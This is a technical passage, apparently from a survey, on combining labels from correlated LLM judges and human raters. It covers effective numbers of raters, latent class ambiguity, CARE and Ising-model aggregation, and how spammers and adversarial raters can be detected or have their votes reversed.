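For repeated runs of one LLM judge, the distinction between a hard item and a shared bias disappears, because whatever misleads one run tends to mislead the others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a jury of such runs by letting the chance of a correct vote vary from item to item. If that chance is close to 0 on some items and close to 1 on the rest, extra votes change little. When all the votes in a jury came from the same Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, a test of LLM judges. The smallest of these models had an accuracy of 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The paper's statistical model predicted jury accuracy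 on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence.

### Different explanations for the same labels

A model that allows for dependence between raters can still give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence if it assumes the wrong form of dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed this in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. They also showed that when there are only a few raters, comparing how well the models fit the data may not reveal which one is wrong.

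For example, suppose three raters label 1,000 responses, half of them harmful. They unanimously call 260 harmful and 260 harmless, and each of the six possible split votes occurs 80 times. The table gives three explanations that reproduce these counts exactly.

| How the raters err | Each rater's accuracy | Unanimous labels that are right | Majority labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on every response | 80% | 98% | 90% |
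| All are right on 36% of responses and flip coins on the rest | 68% | 85% | 68% |
| All are wrong on 15% of responses and err independently on the rest | 64% | 69% | 72% |

No test of fit can distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same labels. A developer who picked the wrong explanation could believe that unanimous labels are almost always right when nearly a third of them are wrong.

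More raters help, but perhaps not enough. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, describes research on two common models of dependence between tests. In a random-effects model, a hidden quantity that varies continuously between patients shifts the results of all the tests. In a finite-mixture model, some patients are so clear-cut that every test is right, and the tests err independently on the others. The two models are typically very difficult to tell apart statistically with ten or fewer tests, yet they can give substantially different estimates of the tests' error rates.

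*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the estimates from three tests, much like the agreement formula above, and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. According to the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up that knowing the answers to even a small share of items makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

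### Nine judges and the effective number of raters

When the answers are known, an analyst can measure the dependence directly, as Guneet Kohli did in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They date from 2024 and 2025 and come from seven developers, several of which have since released much stronger models.

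The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot responses.

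The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would carry as much information as a correlated panel. Suppose *k* raters' errors each have variance *v*, and the average correlation between pairs is *φ̄*. The variance of their average error is (*v*/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*]. For *n* independent raters it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*].

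On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were worth 1.96 on average. Adding more judges could not make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges unless the new judges' errors were less correlated.

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated independent judges. Each had the confusion matrix of a real judge, estimated separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the 100 people. The majority vote of these simulated judges shows how accurate the real judges' vote would be if item difficulty were the only reason their errors were correlated.

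| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of raters | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy: simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy: majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy: Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy: best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

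The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, although finding that judge requires known answers. Dawid and Skene's model was less accurate than majority vote on MNLI, as one would expect if shared errors inflated its estimates of the judges' skill. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only to 72.2%.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of these they chose the same wrong label.

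Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI. Dividing the items into ten levels of difficulty raised the explained share to 13.5%, and at least two thirds of the shortfall remained unexplained on every dataset. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

These figures probably understate how much a difficulty term could explain. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that people find easy and language models find hard counts as easy. A model like GLAD, which estimates difficulty from the judges' own labels, would count it as hard.

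Some of the shared errors may also be matters of opinion. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. But differences of opinion cannot fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

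Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the effective number to 1.9. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much either. The three most correlated pairs were all between judges from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven developers had an effective number of 1.9, lower than the full panel's.

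### Evidence from other models

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reported the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that training a strong model on a weaker model's labels works less well when the two models are similar.

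Studies from the second half of 2026, some with newer judges, found similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that included more expensive models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The jury's median grade was not clearly more accurate than its best member's on any of seven grading tasks. The study also examined 83 cases in which Jev, a cheaper model built for such decisions, was confidently wrong according to the reference labels. The median of three stronger LLM judges matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Such high agreement could also mean that some of the reference labels are wrong.

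*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) avoids that doubt by using outcomes that no rater decides. LLM judges predicted which of two versions of a product would do better in a real trial. Kappa between judges that differed in model or prompt was three to four times as high as kappa between the judges and the actual results. In one comparison of two prompts, the panels for both prompts were unanimous on 36 trials, and their predictions matched on all 36.

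With more than two possible answers, raters can fail on the same item without agreeing on the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses one parameter for how strongly failures cluster on the same problems and another for how often the models that fail choose the same wrong answer. If wrong answers are spread across several options, the correct one can win with a minority of the votes. This helps explain the study's finding that agreement between models can be a good guide to correct reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

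Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model in a panel of up to 67 got the same question wrong. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that chooses among the models' answers. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, the rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high as the pairwise correlations implied. An effective number of raters relies on the same correlations, so it may lead users to underestimate how often all the raters are wrong together.

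Picking raters from different model families makes their errors less correlated, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

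The formula for joint errors shows why lowering the correlation between two raters' errors can do little to reduce the errors they share. Suppose two raters each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Just under 10% of false claims are then accepted by both. Replacing one of them with a rater from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26. But if the new rater accepts 26% of false claims, the share accepted by both will still be just under 10%.

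Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that can prove some shared errors without an answer key. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A rater who accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two raters who each accept both have accepted the same falsehood. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses the errors of consistent raters, because it can't distinguish two raters who accept only the false claim in a pair from two who accept only the true one.

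### Discounting raters from the same source

The simplest remedy is to divide each label's weight by the number of raters in its group. Three copies of a 70% accurate rater then get a weight of one third each, which gives the correct probability of harm, 0.70.

Berti-Equille applied this weighting to the 13 raters and compared grouping them by the model they are built on with grouping them by how often they agree. On the MMLU questions, grouping raters whose agreement passed a preset threshold produced exactly the model families, and both methods raised accuracy from 62% to 72%. On 10,000 questions, with the same raters running in a different setup, accuracy was 70.7% with grouping by family and 67.4% with majority vote.

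Without an answer key, an analyst who groups raters by shared mistakes has to identify those mistakes by comparing labels with the current consensus. If a group of dependent raters has determined that consensus, its members appear to make no mistakes, so their labels are not discounted. When Berti-Equille added simulated raters who all gave the same wrong answer, this method failed, while grouping by model family was unaffected.

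### Modelling what the judges share

Dividing raters into groups does not help if a bias affects the whole panel in varying degrees. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model such biases as hidden factors. Suppose each judge's score depends on the quality of a response and on its length:

scoreⱼ = *a*ⱼ × quality + *b*ⱼ × length + errorⱼ.

If quality and length are independent and each has variance one, the covariance between the scores of judges *j* and *k* is *a*ⱼ*a*ₖ + *b*ⱼ*b*ₖ. A model without the length factor attributes all of it to quality, so it gives extra weight to judges who share a preference for long responses.

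CARE inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the result into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other can be explained by a few hidden factors. The simpler version, CARE-SVD, takes the strongest factor to be quality and estimates each response's quality from the judges' scores. CARE-Tensor uses the links to find three groups of judges whose scores are roughly independent of the other groups' scores, given the hidden factors. It then decomposes the three-way pattern of scores across the groups, much as the spectral methods for Dawid and Skene's model do. If quality and the bias each have two levels, the decomposition has four parts instead of two.

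The labels do not show which factor is quality. CARE assumes that quality produces the strongest shared variation, so if the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, it will estimate length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few human-rated items to choose the factor, or preferring one that affects all judges about equally.

They tested CARE on 11 to 20 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on six tasks. In all but the second, the judges decide which of two texts is better or safer.

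| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 52% | 55% | 55% | 58% | 56% |
| Toxic comments | 69% | 74% | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| PKU: better response | 70% | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| PKU: safer response | 70% | 55% | 74% | 69% | 73% |
| SHP preferences | 63% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 70% |
| Summaries | 60% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

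A version of CARE had the highest accuracy on five of the six tasks, but the best version varied by task. On SHP, CARE-Tensor was the best method and CARE-SVD the worst, so an analyst without known answers would have to guess which to use. On six further tasks that asked for a numerical score, CARE-SVD always had the smallest average error. Its largest reduction in error relative to majority vote was 26.8%, on the UltraFeedback dataset. A plain average of the scores achieved most of that reduction, and CARE-SVD improved on the plain average by 9%.

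### Modelling pairs of judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan model the dependence between each pair of raters directly in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms tend to align with one another. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if rater *j* says "harmful" and 0 otherwise. For each true category,

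Pr(*y*) ∝ exp[Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*y*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*y*ⱼ*y*ₖ],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of raters. The number *h*ⱼ sets how readily rater *j* says "harmful", and a positive *W*ⱼₖ makes raters *j* and *k* more likely to say it together. Both can differ between harmful and harmless responses. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of harm = *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*y*ⱼ + Σ *c*ⱼₖ*y*ⱼ*y*ₖ.

Here *a*ⱼ is the value of *h*ⱼ for harmful responses minus its value for harmless ones, and *c*ⱼₖ is the same difference for *W*ⱼₖ. The constant *b* includes the prevalence.

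If the labels of two raters are as dependent on each other for harmful responses as for harmless ones, *c*ⱼₖ is zero. When this holds for every pair, the consensus is an ordinary weighted vote with adjusted weights. Suppose A and B each have a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Both say "harmful" on 61.6% of harmful responses and 21.6% of harmless ones. If half of all responses are harmful, a response that both label "harmful" has a 74% chance of being harmful, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. The correlation reduces each label's weight from 0.85 to 0.52.

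The pair terms matter when raters share errors mainly in one category. In the example where disclaimers made harmful responses look harmless, A and B shared errors only on harmful responses. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that ignoring such a difference between categories can cause errors that no number of raters will remove, even if every rater is better than chance.

Suppose about 70% of raters call a harmless response "harmless", nearly independently of one another. On a harmful response, some feature sways nearly everyone, so about 90% give the same label, which is "harmful" four times out of five and "harmless" otherwise. If 90% of a large panel says "harmless", the response is therefore harmful, because a harmless one would get a majority of only about 70%. A model that assumes independent raters would instead treat the 90% majority as overwhelming evidence that the response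 is harmless. If half of all responses are harmful, this model mislabels 10% of all responses however large the panel, while the error of a rule that accounts for this pattern approaches zero as the panel grows.

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows this pattern, but in practice the analyst has to infer it from the labels. The full Ising model for six raters has 43 parameters, compared with 13 for Dawid and Skene's. For three raters, the Ising model has 13 parameters but the labels supply only seven independent frequencies, so Albert and Dodd's warning applies fully. Balasubramanian and colleagues fit the model with EM, using an approximation that predicts each rater's label from the others' labels.

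They tested it with six judges from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were to decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
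| Ising, same dependence in both categories | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, dependence differs by category | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Modelling dependence accounts for most of the gain over the weighted vote, except on the summaries, where letting the dependence differ by category adds slightly more. The models learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues set some options by hand "for best performance". If they judged performance by the known answers, the method had help that an analyst without those answers would lack. They also give no results for the best single judge, although in all of Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

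### Why studies disagree about the remedies

Kohli concludes that better aggregation cannot make up for correlated judges, while Zhao and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues report gains that reach ten percentage points or more. These results are compatible because Kohli did not test CARE or an Ising model. Kohli did test one method that uses correlations, choosing weights to minimise the variance of the panel's error. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

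Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel whose effective number of votes is about 2.2, and expects CARE to face the same limit. But that number describes the average of the judges' errors and leaves out the information in their pattern of agreement, which the Ising model uses. This pattern lets a method separate length from quality when some judges respond more to length and others more to quality. If all of them weigh the two in the same proportion, every score contains the same mixture, and no method can separate them without outside information.

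The judges and tasks also differed. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates on MNLI (28% to 36%), so reweighting them couldn't change much. Zhao and colleagues used much smaller models, whose majority vote on Chatbot Arena was barely better than a coin flip. Their judges also gave graded scores, which contain more information than a label. Balasubramanian and colleagues used larger judges, but their tasks had only two categories, while MNLI and SNLI have three.

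Berti-Equille ran several of these methods on the same labels. On the 160 MMLU questions, CARE was right on 58% and majority vote on 62%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CARE scored 68% and majority vote 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A simplified Ising model did no better than majority vote on MMLU and worse on TruthfulQA. Neither method was fully tested, because several raters gave identical answers, which made the covariance matrix impossible to invert without a small correction, and because the original Ising model handles only yes-or-no questions, so Berti-Equille used an approximation.

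The performance of Berti-Equille's own method depended heavily on the composition of the panel. Berti-Equille formed 713 smaller panels from the 13 raters and tested each on four benchmarks. Among randomly chosen panels, discounting by family beat majority vote on MMLU in 98% of those whose largest model family was not the most accurate, with a median gain of 10 percentage points. It lost in 84% of those whose largest family was the most accurate, with a median loss of 3 points. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best rater to the full panel raised majority vote's accuracy from 61% to 81%, while the discounted vote stayed at about 72%.

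Any method that discounts agreement therefore has to assume that the raters who agree most are not the ones who are most often right. Berti-Equille tried to check this from the labels alone, using how often the largest family agreed with everyone else and how often discounting changed the majority's answer. Across all the panels, neither measure was much better than a coin flip at predicting whether discounting would help.

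## Raters who answer wrongly on purpose

Shared mistakes are hard to detect because they look like agreement on the truth. A rater who lies alone is easier to deal with because their answers disagree with everyone else's. An analyst who knows that a rater usually lies can even use that rater's answers as evidence about the correct labels.

### Reversing a vote

Suppose rater D is right on only 20% of responses, whether they are harmful or harmless. In the weighted vote, D's label has a weight of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. A rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of +1.39 and is just as informative. When D says "harmless", the odds of harm rise fourfold. If half of all responses are harmful, and an honest rater with 70% accuracy says "harmful" while D says "harmless", the odds of harm are (0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2) = 9.3 to one, a probability of 0.90.

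Now take a panel of three honest raters, each right 70% of the time, and two adversaries, each right 20% of the time. All five err independently. An analyst who knows these rates can choose between three methods:

| Method | Labels that are right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of all five | 51% |
| Majority vote of the three honest raters | 78% |
| Weighted vote of all five, with the adversaries' votes reversed | 89% |

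The analyst can also estimate the rates from the labels. Suppose D labels the same responses as C, who is 90% accurate, and A, who is 60% accurate. C and A agree on 58% of responses, C and D on 26%, and A and D on 44%. The formula linking agreement to accuracy gives (2*d* − 1)² = (−0.48) × (−0.12) / 0.16 = 0.36, so D's accuracy, *d*, is either 20% or 80%. D usually disagrees with C and A, who usually agree with each other, so D's accuracy must be on the other side of 50% from theirs. If C and A do better than chance, D is right 20% of the time. Raykar and Yu (2012) point out in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm can reverse such a rater's labels automatically.

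Reversing a rater's labels recovers less information when there are more than two categories. If a rater always avoids the correct answer and picks one of the others at random, each label rules out only one option. That is enough to identify the answer to a yes-or-no question, but with four categories it leaves three candidates.

### Detecting spammers

Reversing a spammer's labels doesn't help, because they are unrelated to the true labels. Raykar and Yu measure raters by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is positive for helpful raters, zero for spammers and negative for adversaries. They square this number to get a score that is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a rater who is always right or always wrong.

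| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum − 1 | Score | "Harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 4 |
| Cautious | 95% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| Spammer | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mildly adversarial | 40% | 40% | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| D | 20% | 20% | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Unlike accuracy, the score does not depend on prevalence. A rater who marks everything harmless always scores zero, while D, who is 20% accurate, scores as high as the helpful rater. With more than two categories, a spammer is a rater whose confusion matrix has identical rows, and the score measures how much the rows differ. With four categories, a rater who always picks a wrong answer at random scores only 1/9.

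*Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016) measured how well a model could predict each rater's labels from everyone else's. The study added simulated raters to two medical datasets, one of which contained 75 mammograms labelled by three doctors, and varied how often these raters gave the wrong label. Their labels were hardest to predict when they were wrong half the time. A rater who was wrong 90% of the time was as predictable as one who was wrong 10% of the time, so the measure detects spammers but cannot distinguish liars from honest raters.

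A spammer gets no weight in the weighted vote if the analyst knows the error rates. But if a spammer has labelled only 40 responses, the estimate of that rater's accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points, even when the analyst knows every true category. Spammers therefore add noise to the consensus, and they also cost money. Raykar and Yu's algorithm, SpEM, gives each rater a prior centred on a score of zero and estimates from the labels how narrow it should be. If a rater's labels provide little evidence that the score differs from zero, the prior narrows and the algorithm drops the rater, then re-estimates the consensus from the remaining raters. In their experiments, SpEM was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer raters.

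### The mirror-image solution

The calculation for D relied on C and A doing better than chance. The same three agreement rates would arise if C were right 10% of the time, A 40% and D 80%. Dawid and Skene's model has this ambiguity however many raters and responses there are.

On a yes-or-no question, the model gives a set of labels the probability

Pr(*y*) = *π* ∏ⱼ Pr(*y*ⱼ | harmful) + (1 − *π*) ∏ⱼ Pr(*y*ⱼ | harmless).

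In the first product, a "harmful" label contributes the rater's sensitivity, *s*, and a "harmless" label contributes 1 − *s*. In the second product, they contribute 1 − *c* and *c*, where *c* is the rater's specificity. Replacing *π* with 1 − *π*, every *s* with 1 − *c*, and every *c* with 1 − *s* swaps the two terms, so their sum is unchanged. This holds for every response, so the likelihood of the whole table is also unchanged.

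The table applies the replacement to the three raters from the first worked example, in which A and B call a response harmful and C calls it harmless.

| | Original | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harm | 20% | 80% |
| A: sensitivity, specificity | 75%, 60% | 40%, 25% |
| B: sensitivity, specificity | 65%, 70% | 30%, 35% |
| C: sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 80% | 20%, 10% |
| Probability of these labels | 0.0866 | 0.0866 |
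| Probability that the response is harmful | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The labels would support a harm rate of 20% or 80% equally well, and labelling more responses would not help a developer choose between them. The developer can tell from the labels which raters oppose one another and which are spammers, but not which side is right. This is because exchanging the harmful and harmless classes only changes the sign of each rater's sensitivity + specificity − 1.

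### Which solution the analyst picks

The usual assumption that raters are mostly right can mean several things, including that most raters are right more than half the time or that most labels are right. The panel of three honest raters and two adversaries has a mirror image in which the three are right 30% of the time and the two are right 80% of the time. The first assumption identifies the true version, because three of the five raters are honest, but the second can't distinguish the two versions, because exactly half of the labels are right in each.

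A prior on rater ability can favour the wrong solution. Han and colleagues use priors under which most raters do better than chance. In a model without guessing or their constraint against adversarial raters, these priors favour the true solution over its mirror image by eight to one for a single rater with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and by about 33,000 to one for five such raters. For the mixed panel, however, they favour the mirror image by 1.4 to one, because the adversaries are further below chance than the honest raters are above it.

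Wullschleger and colleagues start their algorithm from the majority vote and check the result afterwards, which they say virtually eliminates the risk of an inverted solution. They argue that an inversion would be likely only if more than half of the labels were wrong, and that such data would be uninformative anyway. But a crowd that is wrong 80% of the time provides as much information as one that is right 80% of the time. The analyst only needs to know which kind of crowd it is, and a few trusted labels could show that.

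### Difficulty and guessing

The ambiguity remains when a model includes item difficulty. Wullschleger and colleagues note that in models that subtract difficulty from ability, swapping the categories and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty gives an equivalent model. If a rater has separate abilities for harmful and harmless items, these must also be swapped.

On an item with difficulty 1, C is right 77% of the time and A 36%. In the mirror image, C's ability is −2.20, A's is −0.41 and the item's difficulty is −1. C is now right 23% of the time and A 64%, so the probability of every label is the same as before. The item that misled the weaker raters is now an easy one on which they do well. Discrimination keeps its sign because it multiplies the whole difference between ability and difficulty. In GLAD, where ability multiplies inverse difficulty, only the abilities change sign.

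A guessing parameter breaks the symmetry because it sets a minimum accuracy on each item. With a minimum of 50%, a rater who is right 80% of the time has no mirror image, since the model rules out an accuracy of 20%. But a 50% minimum assumes that nobody does worse than chance. If D really is lying, the model can only treat D as a guesser, and it loses the information in D's labels. A minimum of 20%, the average under Wullschleger and colleagues' prior, would still allow for D to be lying.

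### Requiring every rater to be helpful

Han and colleagues constrain raters in a way that directly excludes the mirror image. When there is no guessing, a rater's sensitivity on an item of zero difficulty must exceed one minus their specificity. The mirror image always violates this constraint because it turns every helpful rater into an adversary.

The constraint suits a crowd of honest raters and perhaps some near-spammers, which Han and colleagues consider more common than adversaries. They advise against it when the crowd mixes helpful and adversarial raters. The model cannot represent two opposing groups, so in the panel of five it has to treat either the honest raters or the adversaries as spammers. Treating the adversaries as spammers would leave the three honest raters' majority vote, which is right 78% of the time. But the two adversaries agree with each other on 68% of responses,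 while two honest raters agree on only 58%. Treating the honest raters as spammers therefore fits the labels better, with about 22 times the likelihood on a typical set of 100 responses. The consensus follows the adversaries and is right 20% of the time.

Without the constraint, the model can reverse the adversaries' votes, but the analyst must again choose between the two mirror-image solutions. Han and colleagues call the case in which most raters are adversarial an open problem.

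### Separating skill from intention

A rater has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty*, therefore gave each rater a skill and an intention, either honest or adversarial. Let *p* be the probability that the rater can solve the item. It rises with the rater's skill and falls with the item's difficulty:

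*p* = logit⁻¹[*a*ⱼ(skillⱼ − difficultyᵢ)],

where *a*ⱼ sets how quickly the rater's success falls off as items get harder. Anyone who cannot solve an item picks one of its *K* options at random, so intention matters only when the rater knows the answer.

- An honest rater who knows the answer gives it, and is right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*.
- A simple adversary who knows the answer picks one of the wrong options, and is right with probability (1 − *p*)/*K*.
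- A crafty adversary answers easy items correctly and lies on harder ones, and is right with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)/*K*.

Here *q* is the probability that the crafty adversary considers an item easy enough to answer truthfully. It equals logit⁻¹[*b*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ − difficultyᵢ)], where *t*ⱼ is a threshold below the rater's skill and *b*ⱼ sets how sharply the rater's behaviour changes at that threshold. (The paper also divides *pq* by *K* − 1, but the probabilities then sum to one only when *K* = 2.) A spammer is a rater whose skill is far below the difficulty of every item.

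The table gives each type's accuracy on a yes-or-no question. For the three kinds of item, *p* is 96%, 90% and 10%, and *q* is 95%, 10% and 1%.

| Rater | Easy item | Harder item within the rater's skill | Item beyond the rater's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| Simple adversary | 2% | 5% | 45% |
| Crafty adversary | 93% | 14% | 45% |

On a yes-or-no question, the accuracies of an honest rater and a simple adversary of equal skill sum to one. Swapping everyone's intention therefore produces the mirror image again, even though honest raters never do worse than chance. With more options, this symmetry disappears because adversaries can give different wrong answers. If two honest raters and two simple adversaries can all solve a four-option item, the honest raters always agree, while the adversaries agree a third of the time. It can then be possible to identify the honest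 raters from the labels even when most raters are adversaries, provided the adversaries do not coordinate their answers.

A crafty adversary is harder to recognise. If the adversary is skilled enough to solve every item, *p* is close to one and their accuracy is logit⁻¹[*b*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ − difficultyᵢ)]. A model that subtracts difficulty from ability gives the same formula for an honest rater of ability *t*ⱼ who finds hard items misleading. A liar then can't be distinguished by their labels from someone who falls for reassuring disclaimers. The consensus need not be less accurate if the model correctly identifies the hard items, because it will reverse the rater's votes on those items in either case.

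Dawid and Skene's model has no such protection. Suppose an adversary is right on every plain response and wrong on every subtle one, and a fifth of responses are subtle. Two honest raters are each right on 70% of both kinds. The model correctly estimates the adversary's accuracy as 80%, so the adversary appears to be the panel's best member, and the model follows their label unless both honest raters disagree with it. The consensus is then right on 91% of the plain responses but only 49% of the subtle ones. Its overall accuracy is 83%, compared with 70% for either honest rater alone.

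Kurve and colleagues tested only simple adversaries. They fitted the model with a version of EM that alternates between choosing the more likely intention for each rater and adjusting skills and difficulties. Their raters were 100 computer classifiers of very uneven quality, which labelled 100 items at a time from four datasets. In one test on handwritten digits, where the average classifier chose correctly among five options 24% of the time, they replaced 10% of the raters with simple adversaries. Errors by plurality vote, which picks the most common label, rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per 100 items, while the model's errors fell from 9.4 to 5.2.

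Across the 20 comparisons in these experiments, adding adversaries made plurality vote less accurate every time and the model more accurate 18 times. The main exception was the weakest crowd on a dermatology dataset, where the model's errors rose from 24.2 to 32.4. Kurve and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that their method exploits adversaries, but a liar's label is never more informative than an honest label from a rater of the same skill. The model more likely improved because the researchers used it to generate the adversaries' answers, while the classifiers that the adversaries replaced did not follow the model and may have shared mistakes.

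### How accuracy falls as adversaries are added

A calculation with nine independent raters gives a baseline. Honest raters are right 70% of the time and adversaries 30%.

| Adversaries among nine raters | Majority vote | Vote with known adversaries reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 77% | 90% |
| 3 | 67% | 90% |
| 4 | 56% | 90% |

In practice, the analyst has to estimate who the adversaries are, which works well when there are few of them. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated 12 raters, two of them adversaries, with three labels per item. Replacing the adversaries with mediocre raters raised majority vote's accuracy from 81.2% to 85.4%. It raised the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's model only from 88.2% to 88.7%, so the adversaries had reduced that model's accuracy very little.

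Kurve and colleagues also tested a simpler method that gives each rater a single weight. The weight rises when the rater agrees with the current consensus, falls when the rater disagrees, and becomes negative if the rater agrees less often than expected by chance. They simulated crowds with different shares of adversaries and of honest but low-skilled raters. The table gives the average number of mislabelled items over 20 trials.

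| Adversaries | Plurality, 10% low-skilled | Weighted, 10% low-skilled | Plurality, 60% low-skilled | Weighted, 60% low-skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4 | 6.0 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 6.1 | 29.5 | 16.0 |
| 15% | 10.5 | 5.6 | 37.0 | 20.1 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 6.4 | 42.5 | 22.4 |

The adversaries barely affect the weighted vote when few raters are low-skilled. When most raters are low-skilled, too few good labels remain to identify the adversaries, and errors rise by almost half.

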